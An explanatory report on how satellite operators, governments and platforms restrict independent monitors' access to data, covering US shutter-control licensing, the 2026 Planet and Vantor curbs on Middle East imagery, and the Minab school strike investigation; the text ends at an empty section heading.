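# How Data Providers Can Cut Off Independent Monitors: Satellite Images, Social Media Data and Frontier AI Models

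## Who independent monitors are and what they need from providers

Much of the outside scrutiny of governments and companies depends on data that another organisation owns, such as satellite images, social media posts or the outputs of artificial intelligence (AI) models. The owner can delay or narrow the data, charge more for them or stop supplying them. On 22 February 2022 a student at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies in California used a radar image from the satellite company Capella Space to spot a Russian military unit beside a highway near Belgorod, close to the Ukrainian border. The next afternoon, when it was about three in the morning in Belgorod, a second student noticed a traffic jam at exactly that spot on Google Maps. White (2022) recalls in *The day Middlebury graduate students detected the start of the Russia-Ukraine war* that Vladimir Putin announced the invasion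 roughly an hour later.

Capella sells radar images, and Google makes its traffic layer for commuters. Neither company had set out to track an army. "And we saw it in a traffic app," the students' professor, Jeffrey Lewis, said in Vice's *Google Maps Live Traffic Showed the Russian Invasion of Ukraine*.

Independent monitors, such as the Middlebury team, are journalists, academics, watchdog groups or outside evaluators who check a government or company without working for it. Providers are the satellite operators, social media platforms and AI developers that hold the data or systems monitors need. Some monitors rely on one provider for years. Airwars, a London group that investigates harm to civilians in war, has used images from Planet Labs, a San Francisco company with more than two hundred satellites, to document the effects of US strikes in Yemen. It also used them to identify the Israeli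 vehicles that probably carried out the 2023 attack that killed the Reuters journalist Issam Abdallah, according to Columbia Journalism Review's *Blind Spots* (2026).

These groups do open-source investigation, which means establishing facts from material that anyone can lawfully obtain or buy. (This is unrelated to open-source software.) Engelsberg Ideas' *Democratised and declassified* points out that publicly available information is not always free, and that Bellingcat, the best-known investigative group in the field, pays for some of its data.

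The students could read a map on a screen, but a monitor studying ten million posts needs an application programming interface (API), through which a program requests data or model outputs from a provider's servers. The detail visible in a satellite image depends largely on its resolution, the ground distance that one pixel covers; a smaller figure means more detail. A car 4.5 metres long spans fifteen pixels at 30 centimetres but less than half a pixel at ten metres, where an analyst looking for a column of vehicles has to infer its presence from other evidence.

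### The hope placed in outsiders

Some intelligence scholars came to expect that people like the Middlebury students would catch warning signs that spy agencies miss. In the fullest version of this argument, *I Spy a Problem*, Zegart (2023) says US agencies fail more because of how they organise themselves than because they lack money or facts. In 2000, 50 to 60 CIA officials had access to information about two of the future hijackers of 11 September 2001, but for about a year and a half nobody put the men on the State Department's watchlist, because the agency had never been in the habit of watchlisting suspected terrorists. The agencies also collect more than their staff can read. One soldier in the Middle East counted 10,000 classified emails in 120 days.

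Outsiders increase the number of people watching, and they can share a finding with anyone immediately without exposing a secret source. Until recently, they had few images to study. Zegart counts more than five thousand satellites in orbit and notes that newer constellations pass over the same place several times a day. An analyst can therefore see a site change instead of guessing from one old photograph.

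In 2020, Iran's government said that a small fire had broken out in an industrial shed. Within hours, two researchers working separately with only their computers and the internet showed that the building was a centrifuge assembly facility at Natanz, Iran's main uranium enrichment site. In 2021, researchers at the Federation of American Scientists found more than a hundred suspected missile silos under construction in western China, shortly after other analysts had found another field. CNAS's *Commercial satellites — not U.S. intelligence — revealed China’s missile program* (2021) treats this as the end of a near-monopoly held by governments. One of the researchers involved, writing for the Carnegie Corporation of New York, describes how the domes over the silos made them identifiable, and estimates that three of the fields have room for 320 new silos, more than double the number Russia operates.

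These cases support a somewhat narrower claim than the one about missed warnings. Nobody outside the agencies can tell whether the agencies already knew about the silos, and Washington had been publicly warning of an invasion of Ukraine before any student opened Google Maps. The outsiders clearly did put facts on the public record, where a government could no longer keep them to itself or easily deny them. That is very valuable, but it is different from preventing a surprise. Even a correct warning may not be heeded. Before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, civilian volunteers in southern Israel who eavesdropped on Hamas communications reported its training exercises, and security leaders ignored them, according to press accounts collected in The Conversation's *How new reports reveal Israeli intelligence underestimated Hamas and other key weaknesses*.

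Outsiders also get things wrong. After the Boston Marathon bombing in 2013, users of the discussion site Reddit named two innocent people as suspects, and mainstream outlets repeated the claim. Zegart raises this case and adds that satellite images can reveal a silo but not what a country's leaders intend to do with it. The usual defence is that monitors check one another, but this requires the monitors doing the checking to have the images too. Defense One's *Today, Everyone's a Nuclear Spy* (2019) describes how an Iranian opposition group claimed in 2015 that the company Maritan was hiding a nuclear facility under its Tehran office. Lewis's team showed in less than a week that the evidence was false, partly because satellite images showed no construction at the site.

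Zegart writes that commercial satellites offer "eyes in the sky for anyone who wants them", and that today's technologies are "not easily restricted". Both statements assume that companies will keep selling images, an assumption that advocates of independent satellite monitoring seldom spelled out. Planet, the only commercial operator that photographs most of the Earth's land about once a day, stopped its regular supply of new images of much of the Middle East in 2026. Benjamin Strick, an open-source investigator, told Columbia Journalism Review that relying on single vendors with large defence contracts is "clearly fragile".

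Continuity matters more for warning than for almost any other use. As White explains, analysts look for departures from what is normal, and they can only know what is normal if they have been watching all along. The unit near Belgorod stood out because its vehicles were in formation by the road, while other units had set up camp. A monitor who can only buy one picture after the event may confirm damage but would never have noticed the vehicles. Logan Williams of Bellingcat similarly says that Planet's coverage helped his team find stories nobody had told them to look for and follow ships that hide or fake their positions while smuggling stolen grain.

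### Five terms of access

Providers usually set terms of access rather than simply opening or closing their data. These terms cover who may use the data, which data they may use, how soon, at what price and for what purposes. A change to any one of these terms could have prevented the Belgorod finding while Capella and Google kept serving other customers.

Monitors first need providers to accept them as customers. If Capella had sold only to governments, the students would have seen a traffic jam but had no reason to connect it with a military unit. Operators do restrict who can get their images. Vantor, a large US operator formerly called Maxar, has contracts with fewer news organisations than Planet, and after the war with Iran began in 2026 it moved to limit who could use its images of the conflict, according to GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists’ Access to Images from the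 Iran War* (2026).

A provider could also have kept every customer but left that stretch of road out of the data, or supplied it at a resolution too coarse to tell vehicles apart. Blurring has the same effect. The Federation of American Scientists' *Training the next generation of nuclear analysts* says that Google has agreed more than once to censor images at governments' request, and calls broad obfuscation a direct threat to the public's ability to scrutinise governments.

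Delays are harder to notice, because a late image is still complete. Had the radar image arrived two weeks after 22 February, it would have shown where an invading force used to be. Delays do less harm to investigations of past events, but they still matter. Carlos Gonzalez, head of research at Bellingcat, told GIJN that a two-week delay mostly reduces how certain his team can be early on, so it has to qualify its findings until the images arrive. Strick says the critical period is the first 24 to 72 hours after a strike, while competing accounts can still be challenged.

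Price mainly limits monitors who need many images. Airbus, the European manufacturer, charges in the low hundreds of dollars for a single high-resolution image, which a newsroom can afford when it needs to settle one question. But at $200 an image, watching one site every day for a year would cost $73,000, and a team that does not yet know which site to watch needs images of many sites.

The last term, permitted use, changed within days. Google switched off the public traffic layer for Ukraine, though not for the Russian side of the border, where the students had seen the jam. Culliford (2022), in *Google temporarily disables Google Maps live traffic data in Ukraine*, reported that drivers using the app's turn-by-turn navigation in the area still had live traffic information. So Google was still collecting the data, but an analyst in California could no longer use the map to see where traffic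 had stopped in Ukraine. Google said it acted for the safety of local communities, after consulting regional authorities among others. This was a serious reason, because a map that reveals an armoured column can presumably also reveal a crowd of people trying to flee.

### Data about others and data about oneself

A satellite operator usually holds data about third parties, so it has little reason of its own to hide its images. When Planet's images helped reporters attribute a missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, to the United States, the finding embarrassed the Pentagon but did not harm Planet's reputation. If an operator cuts off a feed, the cause is probably its customers, its government or its fear of what a buyer might do with the images. Because roads and schools are out in the open, a second operator can photograph them.

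Platforms and AI developers are in a different position when monitors study their conduct, because the provider is then also the party under observation. A researcher who wants to know whether Facebook spreads false stories needs data from its owner, Meta, which once let outsiders search public posts through a tool called CrowdTangle but later closed it. An outsider who wants to know what an AI model can do needs the developer's permission to test it and also relies on system cards, the reports that developers write about their own models. In both cases, the provider has a direct interest in the result, and no competitor has a copy of its internal records.

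The distinction depends more on what the monitor is asking than on the type of company. The Middlebury students also used TikTok, where they found a video of the same Russian unit on the road. In that case TikTok was a source of evidence about someone else's actions. If the students had asked why TikTok showed the video to some users and not to others, they would have been studying TikTok itself.

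### Customers, regulators and legal exposure

Even a provider with nothing of its own to hide has to consider its customers' interests. Defence and intelligence work is the fastest-growing part of Planet's business and expanded by more than 50 percent in 2025, so the governments that monitors most want to check are often also an operator's most important customers. It is hard for outsiders to establish how much this influences any particular decision, because a company can act on what it expects a client to want without ever receiving an order.

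A large customer has a second, better documented kind of influence, because it can buy images and share them. From 2022, the US State Department's Conflict Observatory paid outside researchers, including Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab, to document war crimes in Ukraine. According to the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, it gave the programme access to commercial images through a system that serves federal agencies. The Yale lab's director, Nathaniel Raymond, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that this was the first large-scale effort to get such data to independent researchers, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. Early in 2025, the State Department withheld the money and the researchers also lost their satellite images, KRDO reported.

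In the same season, Ukraine's own forces lost access to images that the US government had bought, including Maxar's (Haworth, Pshemyskiy and colleagues, 2025, *Ukrainian forces lose access to Maxar satellite imagery via the US*). The Yale lab survived on private donations (Yale Daily News, *Efforts to find missing Ukrainian children sustained by individual donors*). By December 2025 it was again publishing findings from satellite images. It reported on mass killings in the Sudanese city of El Fasher, where it identified at least 150 clusters of objects consistent with human remains (JURIST, 2025, *Yale researchers document evidence of mass killings in Sudan’s El-Fasher*). A monitor can therefore survive losing a sponsor's images, though this lab came close to shutting.

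The regulator's power over satellite operators is more formal. Since 1992, every commercial satellite operator in the United States has needed a licence from the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The licence terms include shutter control, the government's legal power to order an operator to stop collecting or distributing images. The government has never formally used this power and may not need to, because a company that depends on a licence has good reason to take even an informal request seriously.

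Providers face legal risk even when no regulator has contacted them. In May 2026 the United States imposed sanctions on three Chinese firms for supplying satellite images to Iran, Columbia Journalism Review reported, and one of the three had also made images of US military activity public. Satellite operators cannot easily control where an image goes after they sell it, so the cautious choice is to sell fewer. When the magazine asked Airbus about its policy on images of the region, a spokesperson said only that the company complies with sanctions, export controls and other international rules. Social media platforms worry instead about personal data, because if a researcher leaks users' posts or messages, the platform may have to answer to those users and to a privacy regulator. The risk is real, but it also gives a company that would rather avoid scrutiny a respectable reason to refuse access,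 and the monitor usually cannot tell which motive is behind the refusal.

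## How governments and operators withhold satellite images

A satellite operator that declines to sell an image may be obeying an order, keeping to a contract, agreeing to a request or following its own policy. The customer sees much the same result in each case, an image that arrives late or blurred or never appears in the catalogue. But each reason rests on a different authority, which determines whether anyone can object. Most of the examples here are American because the United States licenses both Planet and Vantor.

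### Orders under an operating licence

The US government's formal power to withhold commercial satellite images dates from the Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992, which Congress passed before any private imaging satellite existed. The Outer Space Treaty makes each state responsible for authorising and supervising what its companies do in orbit, so operators would need some kind of licence even if the government had no concerns about their images. The act made the Secretary of Commerce responsible for licensing, and the Secretary has delegated this to the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA).

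For most of the time since then, shutter control was close to open-ended. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2017), the government could restrict certain data to itself and to recipients it approved. Licences also placed permanent limits on routine operations, which agencies settled among themselves without public comment. For example, according to NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), which explains the rule that replaced this system, American companies could not collect radar images finer than 0.5 metres, while some foreign competitors were selling them at 0.24 metres.

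The Commerce Department changed course because of this kind of competition. In 2006 there were roughly 29 imaging systems outside the United States. By 2020 NOAA estimated that foreign operators had launched or planned more than 250 others, and more than 40 foreign countries had their own systems. When anyone can buy such images abroad, restricting American companies reduces their sales and protects very little.

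The 2020 rule, Part 960 of Title 15 of the federal regulations, therefore bases its restrictions on whether similar data is available from foreign sources. When a company applies for a licence, Commerce checks who else offers substantially the same raw data. If operators outside Commerce's control do, the system goes into Tier 1 and is exempt from shutter control. If only other American licensees do, it goes into Tier 2, and the company must obey shutter orders, which the rule calls limited-operations directives. If nobody else does, it goes into Tier 3, where the company must obey the same orders and may also have to accept extra temporary conditions. These lapse within three years unless the Secretary of Defense or the Secretary of State personally asks for longer. Commerce can move a system to a less restrictive tier once foreign competitors offer comparable data.

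Whether images are "substantially the same" depends partly on how sharp they are, how often the system returns to a place and how long it can keep watching, according to eCFR's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020), the government's continuously updated online copy of the rule. Planet covers most of the Earth's land daily, which no other commercial operator matches, so Planet's fleet could arguably be subject to orders even though foreign companies sell sharper single pictures. The tier Commerce assigns to a fleet determines whether the government can order the operator to stop or can only ask.

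Suppose the Secretary of Defense wants to withhold images of a stretch of coast during a military operation. The secretary first consults the Director of National Intelligence, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and, if there is time, the Secretary of Commerce. Only the Defense Secretary or acting secretary can make the decision. He or she then sends Commerce a written determination describing the national security interest at risk, and Commerce immediately notifies the operators. The Secretary of State has the same power where foreign policy or an international obligation is at stake. A Commerce Secretary who disagrees must still impose the restriction while taking the dispute to the president's national security adviser and finally to the president.

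Under a 2017 memorandum between the departments, which Commerce attached to the 2020 rule as an appendix, officials are supposed to impose conditions for the "smallest area and for the shortest period necessary". They also have to consider milder steps than a ban, such as delaying the images, lowering their quality or narrowing the satellite's field of view. Outsiders can't enforce these otherwise strong protections, because the memorandum ends with a statement that it creates no legal rights. If a restriction covers too large an area or lasts too long, it is up to other officials to correct it.

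The appeals procedure does not help much either. An operator has 21 days to challenge its tier or a licence condition on the grounds that Commerce acted arbitrarily, broke the law or made a clear factual error. But the rule allows no appeal to the extent that a case involves "the conduct of military or foreign affairs functions", an exception that would probably cover any wartime shutter order.

Customers have no part in the procedure. Commerce must tell the operators and the White House about an order, but it is not required to tell the people who buy the images. It also may not release information from the Defense Department without that department's approval, unless a law requires it. A newsroom would probably learn of an order from the operator, if at all. If a government asks for images of its own territory, every licensee must offer them on reasonable terms unless the law or the licence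 forbids it, though a journalist who wants to check what that government is doing has no similar right.

### Why the press would struggle to sue

American courts almost never let officials stop a newspaper from publishing something it already has. In 1971, for example, the Supreme Court refused to let the Nixon administration block publication of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. A shutter order takes effect earlier, by keeping the newspaper from getting the image at all. Columbia Journalism Review explains that such an order is largely insulated from a First Amendment challenge because the government directs it at a corporation rather than a news publisher. The newspaper can still print any image it has, but it has no constitutional right to make a private company sell it one.

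The operator would be in a better position to sue, since the order would restrict its own business. But it accepted the possibility of such orders when it took the licence, and it may have government contracts it does not want to risk.

A reasonable counterargument is that an order meant solely to keep pictures from the public amounts to censorship, whoever receives it. A company that sells images to newsrooms every day is also more like a news agency than a camera manufacturer. No court has had to consider this argument in a challenge to a shutter order, because the government has never formally issued one.

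### The resolution limit on images of Israel

Shutter control is temporary by design, but the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, which Congress passed in 1996, sets a standing limit on images of Israel. American operators may not distribute images of the country that are more detailed than those already available from commercial sources. The Secretary of Commerce publishes the resolution limit. It applies in all three tiers, including to systems exempt from shutter orders, and covers both the images and products made from them. In practice, officials also applied it to Gaza and the West Bank.

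Before 2020, US companies could not sell satellite images of Israel sharper than two metres per pixel. At that resolution a car is about two pixels long, and an analyst can see that a large building has collapsed but may miss a hole in a roof. In 2018 the Oxford archaeologists Andrea Zerbini and Michael Fradley showed in the journal *Space Policy* that companies outside the United States were already selling much sharper images of the area. In July 2020 the US Commerce Department changed the limit to 0.4 metres, which makes the same car about eleven pixels long. A US operator whose satellites can resolve 30 centimetres still has to coarsen its images of Israel before it sells them.

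The archaeologists could make progress because Congress had tied the limit to a fact that anyone can check in a catalogue. The test is still fairly demanding. NOAA treats data as available only if buyers outside government can obtain them readily and consistently, so one sharp image from one dealer would not be enough. For Israel the source must also be commercial, which rules out free images from a foreign government's satellites. Outsiders can meet this test, but to challenge a shutter order they would have to show that the Secretary of Defense was wrong about a military risk, and the evidence for that is usually secret.

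### Buying up the supply

In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, the Pentagon kept satellite images of the country off the market by buying them. Ikonos, owned by the Colorado company Space Imaging, was the only commercial satellite that could photograph Afghanistan at high resolution. The Pentagon's mapping agency paid roughly $1.9 million a month for all the available tasking, meaning the right to tell the satellite where to point. The exclusive arrangement lasted about two months.

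The Pentagon already had a legal power to restrict the images, but using it would have required a formal decision, and news organisations might have gone to court over it. Buying the images avoided both. A newspaper that wanted a picture of Kandahar found that another customer had already booked all of the satellite's capacity. Space Imaging had no reason to complain, because it had sold everything it could produce. Any review would have been a government spending review, where the usual question is whether the price was fair.

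The method depended on a single seller. Today the Pentagon would have to make the same deal with Airbus and operators in Asia, some of which would refuse. It could probably still buy priority on the best American satellites over one city for a few days, but it could no longer buy all the commercial images of a country at war.

### Leverage through contracts

Regular purchases give a government influence over an image company that a single deal does not. The National Reconnaissance Office, which runs America's spy satellites, reportedly spends about $400 million a year on commercial images, mostly ordinary optical ones, though the exact sum is classified (Breaking Defense, *House intel committee props up FY26 funding for NRO commercial imagery buys*, 2025). In 2025 the White House cut the money for these purchases and the House Intelligence Committee voted to restore it. A company waiting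 on such a dispute has good reason not to annoy either side, so officials would seldom need to mention the contract.

A government can also stop sharing images it has bought. Ukraine's armed forces had been using commercial images through an unclassified US government platform, so their access depended on the US government as well as the satellite companies. In March 2025, after President Trump paused the flow of intelligence and aid to Ukraine, the United States temporarily suspended that access. It could do this as a customer, without invoking a licence or ordering a satellite to stop. The licensing rules still allowed Ukraine to buy images from the same companies with its own money.

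Users of a shared account have very little protection against this. The operator still sells the images, and other customers notice nothing. Users also have no obvious decision to appeal, because a buyer does not normally have to share what it has bought. Yale's Humanitarian Research Lab was in the same position when it lost its State Department support that year.

The suspension also hurt the United States, because using this leverage gave other governments a reason to depend less on American satellites. Columbia Journalism Review reports that companies such as Vantor then saw growing interest from governments around the world in building their own "sovereign" satellites and data feeds.

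### Requests and company policies

After the war in Gaza began in October 2023, Planet and Maxar (now Vantor) began to limit or delay images of the region, although no shutter order required them to. Researchers had gained the right to much sharper American images of Gaza only three years earlier, when the legal limit was loosened. Nathaniel Raymond, the Yale lab's director, regards such limits by companies as "business as usual". He said the only difference with the 2026 restrictions was that the public knew about them.

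Governments can also ask satellite companies that they do not license to withhold images. In May 2024 Ukraine announced that it had signed a memorandum with several satellite companies to limit the distribution of images of its territory, because it feared that Russia would exploit the images. Ukraine did not name the companies, so a researcher who found a gap in the images could not tell whether the memorandum, the weather or a busy satellite was responsible.

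Under a standing policy, Vantor reserves the right to apply what it calls enhanced access controls during geopolitical conflicts. According to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, these controls can restrict who may request new images and who may buy existing ones. They can apply wherever the US military and its allies are "actively operating", and in areas "actively targeted by adversaries". Read literally, the first phrase alone covers a large part of the world. The restriction on existing images also matters because monitors need older images to compare with new ones.

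Vantor said that the US government had not contacted it about the war with Iran and that its policies had been consistent for years. No public evidence contradicts this. The company may share its military customers' view of the danger. Planet, by contrast, told its customers that it began withholding images indefinitely in 2026 after a government request.

### Why a request can go further than an order

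Under the 2020 rule, the US government is quite likely to get more images withheld by asking operators than by ordering them. It can order limits only on systems without foreign competitors, but it can send a request to any American operator, whatever its tier, and to foreign operators. The Commerce Department exempted many systems from shutter control because it thought that withholding images would be less effective when foreign companies sold the same kind. The government doesn't have to consider foreign competition before making a request.

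The 2020 rule also stopped officials from adding conditions to a licence after issuing it, unless the company asks for a change. This was sensible for businesses that spend years building a satellite, but it left officials with fewer formal tools when a new concern arose. That may be partly why they turned to requests.

A request has no required limits either, because the rule about the smallest area and the shortest period is meant for orders. To be safe, a company that agrees to help may withhold images of a larger area than it needs to. The current restrictions cover wide areas of the Gulf, Gaza and Lebanon, including places where US forces are not officially stationed, according to a New York Times video report summarised in *US blocks satellite imagery to conceal the impact of its strikes* (Abdel-Ghani, 2026). To order the same restrictions, the Secretary of Defense would have had to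 sign a determination naming the interest at risk in those places, whereas a much more junior official could request them by phone.

Requests are also very hard to challenge in court. When a company agrees to one, the decision to withhold the images is formally its own, and a private company may sell to whomever it likes. A newspaper would have to show that officials had coerced the company and that the company would otherwise have sold the image. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), a case about officials who had pressed social media companies to remove posts, the Supreme Court faced a similar problem. It dismissed the case because the platforms had their own policies and reasons for removing posts, and the plaintiffs had not tied the removals closely enough to the government's pressure. A newspaper would face the same difficulty if the satellite operator had a long-standing policy on conflict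 zones.

There are decent arguments for governments making informal requests instead of issuing orders. A request is quick, which matters if troops are in immediate danger. Officials can explain a threat in confidence, and the company, which knows its own data, can suggest delaying images that the government might otherwise have blocked entirely. The company can also make exceptions, as Planet has said it will for images in the public interest, and it can refuse, at least in principle.

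These advantages are strongest in the first few days of an emergency, when there is no time for procedure, and much weaker after several months. By then officials have had time to write down a reason and define an area. If an operator is still withholding images at their request, the effect is the same as under an order, but without the safeguards.

### The House proposal of 2026

In July 2026 the House Intelligence Committee proposed to write part of this into law. Its summary of the annual intelligence bill (House Intelligence Committee, 2026) lists a measure to "enforce restrictions on commercial remote sensing companies under contract with the U.S. government" to stop them from releasing "sensitive imagery that could harm national security" to the public. The summary does not define sensitive imagery or specify who would decide what counts.

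Abdel-Ghani also reports that the committee has asked the Defense Department and the Director of National Intelligence for a new plan to regulate satellite companies that hold government contracts. The immediate result might therefore be a plan rather than a ban, and much would depend on its contents.

*Intel Authorization Act Proposes Limiting Commercial EO Access*, from the space trade publication Payload, says the measure would effectively end operators' ability to regulate themselves. That goes a little beyond the summary, which concerns only companies under contract, but the difference may be small in practice because the big American operators sell to the government. A restriction attached to a contract could apply even to a company whose satellites are exempt from shutter control, and even if identical foreign images were available. Congress would be using procurement to restore some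 of the control that Commerce gave up in 2020.

The companies have said little in public. Vantor told Payload that it was reviewing the bill. ICEYE, a radar satellite company, hoped that the Director of National Intelligence would give commercial operators "a seat at the table". Their caution is understandable, since the same bill would encourage intelligence agencies to use more commercial images. A statute would at least let monitors read the rule and argue about it, which the present arrangement does not. They would gain much less if the important definitions ended up in a contract or a classified annex.

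The proposal is not law. Its sponsor introduced the bill, H.R. 9624, U.S. Congress' *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), on 9 July 2026. The committee amended it and approved it by voice vote on 20 July, the latest action BillTrack50 (2026) lists. The committee met behind closed doors and released an unclassified version afterwards, according to Federal News Network's *AI, audits and OSINT featured in House intel bill* (2026).

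The bill goes next to the full House, as JNS's *House panel advances intelligence bill requiring new Iran threat assessment* reported after the committee's vote. The Senate has its own version, which the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* explains, and the two chambers would have to agree on one text. House provisions do not always make it into the final law. The previous year's House bill included major reforms to how intelligence agencies handle open-source material, but that year's law included none of them.

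## The 2026 restrictions on images of the Middle East

When the House committee took up its bill in July 2026, the two main American operators had already been withholding images of the Middle East for about four months, without a new law or public shutter order. The restrictions grew out of the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February. For the first few days, Planet's customers could follow the war almost as it happened. A day after the first strikes, WYSU's *Satellite images provide view inside Iran at war* (2026) showed smoke still rising over the Konarak naval base in southern Iran. On 2 March, CNN showed a smoking operations centre at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait, where an Iranian drone had just killed six American service members. Columbia Journalism Review notes that the Pentagon had not yet given details of the attack.

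Pictures from the ground were scarce. Iran had blocked most Western media and nearly all communications with the outside world, and Gulf governments detained dozens of people while trying to suppress images of Iranian drone attacks. Investigators therefore depended on satellites more than they do in Ukraine, where soldiers and residents film much of the war.

### From four days to no date at all

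Planet normally supplies images within hours of taking them. On 6 March it told customers that it would hold new images of the Gulf states and adjacent conflict zones for 96 hours. The delay did not apply to images of Iran itself. According to Agence France-Presse's *Leading satellite firm to hold back Gulf state images* (2026), Planet called the delay temporary and said it wanted to protect people on the ground. It did not say whether US officials had asked for it.

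A few days later, Planet lengthened the delay to 14 days and expanded the area it covered to include all of Iran and nearby allied bases. Planet notified customers on 9 March, according to CBS News' *Satellite companies curb access to Mideast imagery*. Arana (2026), in *US satellite firm extends Middle East image delay*, reported the company's statement on 10 March. By then, Planet had released no images taken after 6 March of an area from Egypt to the Gulf, including Turkey and Djibouti.

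Planet said it had consulted experts inside and outside government. Planet and Vantor both said that no government had ordered them to restrict access, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*. But a company can truthfully say this even after officials have discussed their concerns with it at length, so the denials reveal little about how either company reached its decision.

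On 4 April, Planet was more direct, telling customers by email that the US government had asked all satellite image providers to voluntarily withhold images of a designated area indefinitely. BBC's *More than 50 Iranian military bases damaged in US strikes* later identified the Pentagon as the source of the request. Planet applied the new restriction to images taken since 9 March and expected to keep it until the conflict ended. Images of places outside the area stayed available, according to The Wire's *Trump asks satellite imaging firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold visuals*.

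By 4 April, the 14-day delay should have given customers access to images taken up to about 21 March. Because the new rule was backdated, it closed off almost two weeks of images that Planet's earlier rule had treated as old enough to release.

Planet replaced its regular feed with what it called managed distribution, a form of managed access in which the provider decides case by case what to release. Customers could ask for images that they needed urgently for critical work or that were in the public interest, with Planet deciding what the public interest was. This can work for a newsroom that already knows which building it wants to see. It is much less useful for finding a strike that nobody has reported, because the journalist has to name the place before seeing a picture of it.

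### Vantor's denial

Planet wrote that the government had asked every provider, but Vantor told Reuters that the government had not contacted it. In March, Vantor had said that it "independently determines" its controls and that no government or military organisation had required them.

Both companies may be telling the truth. Vantor never released images of American or allied military bases even before the war, and its standing policy already let it limit sales in conflict zones, so officials may have seen no need to ask. Alternatively, a firm that routinely receives official "guidance" about sensitive areas might not think of it as a request. *США ограничивают доступ к спутниковым снимкам Ирана и зон конфликта* (Рудич, 2026), a second-hand account of a New York Times investigation, reports that US intelligence officials have confirmed giving companies such guidance.

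The government has not clarified this. When Columbia Journalism Review asked, the Commerce Department, NOAA and the National Reconnaissance Office declined to comment, and the National Security Council did not reply. Among the smaller operators, BlackSky declined to comment, and Capella, whose radar image had shown the Russian unit near Belgorod, did not respond.

Vantor's restrictions are also harder to date than Planet's, because the company announced no fixed delay. In early March it was still giving the press high-resolution pictures of the region, mostly of damage to Iranian sites. Susanne Hake, a Vantor executive, wrote at the time that widely available images make it "much harder to obscure what is actually happening". Within days, Vantor had stopped its occasional releases of images from the Gulf.

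### What Planet restored in July

By 3 July Planet had reopened more than 250,000 high-resolution images of about 800 places in Iran, according to a BBC investigation. Israel National News' *Satellite photos show scope of damage to Iran* (2026) describes the places as military sites. Cedar News' *صور أقمار صناعية تكشف للمرة الأولى حجم الأضرار في المنشآت النووية والعسكرية* carries the BBC's Arabic text, in which Planet said that delays remained elsewhere in the region and that it would keep deciding what to release there, because of concerns about national security and people's safety. Areas still restricted included Iraq, Lebanon, Israel and Gaza.

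Two days later the trade publication SatNews reported that Planet had lifted its restrictions across the Middle East, but it cited no notice or named source. The BBC's account is more reliable on this point because it quotes the company on the areas that remained closed.

Verified videos had already shown strikes in the areas the BBC studied, around Isfahan and the port city of Bushehr, but the reopened images showed more of what the strikes had hit. At one base south of Isfahan, they showed more than 60 badly damaged or destroyed structures. They also showed craters on several runways, some of which Iran had since repaired.

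US strikes on Iran resumed on 7 July. Later reports are difficult to reconcile with the BBC's. Two days later, Рудич described high-resolution images of Iran as restricted and did not mention the restoration. At the end of August, Middle East Eye's *US satellite imagery restrictions leave journalists in the dark* (2026) still named Iran alongside Gaza. There is no clear public sign that Planet formally restricted images of Iran again after 7 July.

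The reports may conflict less than they seem to, because Planet apparently reopened an archive. Segye Ilbo's *이란, 美공습에 군사·핵시설 수십곳 잿더미…위성사진 포착* says the images run from early March to the end of June. Releasing old pictures of 800 places does not commit Planet to supplying new pictures of the whole country. A reporter could study the March damage in Isfahan and still have no image of a strike from the night before.

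Elsewhere in the region, the restrictions appear to have continued into December 2026. The wide limits that Abdel-Ghani described were in place in mid-November. Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) mentioned Gaza and southern Lebanon on 30 November, and NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026) described the limits as current on 2 December. At least two of these articles draw on the New York Times, so they aren't fully independent.

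Some images are still published. Abdel-Ghani's article includes a Planet image of an airport in Saudi Arabia taken on 18 September, which Reuters apparently distributed on the 30th. That 12-day gap is close to the old two-week delay, but one image isn't enough to establish whether Planet has returned to a fixed delay for Saudi Arabia or made an exception.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, and killed about 175 people, most of them children. Iranian media reported the strike within hours. Reuters, citing two US officials, then reported that the US was probably but not certainly responsible, and the Pentagon said it was investigating, according to Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026). A newspaper could print these claims as unverified or try to establish the facts itself.

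Reporters could not visit the school, so they used satellite images from Planet. Open-source investigator Benjamin Strick said the images showed disturbed ground and structural damage. BBC's *Concerns after satellite provider restricts Iran images following US pressure* includes a picture of the aftermath with scorch marks around the area. These images established that the school had been struck and how badly, but they could not show who was responsible, because a satellite image taken after an explosion does not show the missile or where it came from.

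Investigators had to combine the images with videos to identify the weapon. News organisations that did so concluded that a Tomahawk cruise missile fired by the United States was probably responsible, according to Storybench's *Satellite companies block journalists’ access to images from the Iran War*. The Pentagon at first disputed American responsibility. By 6 April, according to GIJN, numerous news organisations were reporting that a US military investigation had reached the same conclusion as the journalists. Columbia Journalism Review reported in May that the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, had nevertheless told Congress that the strike was still under investigation. The attribution has strong support, though much of the official support comes through press reports.

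The Minab investigation began before Planet restricted anything, and the first delay would not have affected it because that delay excluded Iran. Strick thinks images matter most in the first 24 to 72 hours, a period that ended on 3 March. Even the shortest delay, 96 hours, would have kept a picture taken on the day of the strike from newsrooms until 4 March if it had covered Iran. A 14-day delay would have kept it from them until 14 March. Under the April rule, an editor would have had to persuade Planet to release the picture or wait until July, when it would have become available only if Minab was among the 800 places.

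The attribution to the United States might have survived a delay, because the videos would have existed anyway and Reuters already had its two officials. But reporters would have lacked independent evidence of the damage in those first days. Strick says that without the early images the strike risked becoming "a contested claim rather than a documented event". This seems right for the first two weeks. After that, a late image can still correct the record, but officials will have had two weeks to deny responsibility without a picture to contradict them.

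### What investigators lost

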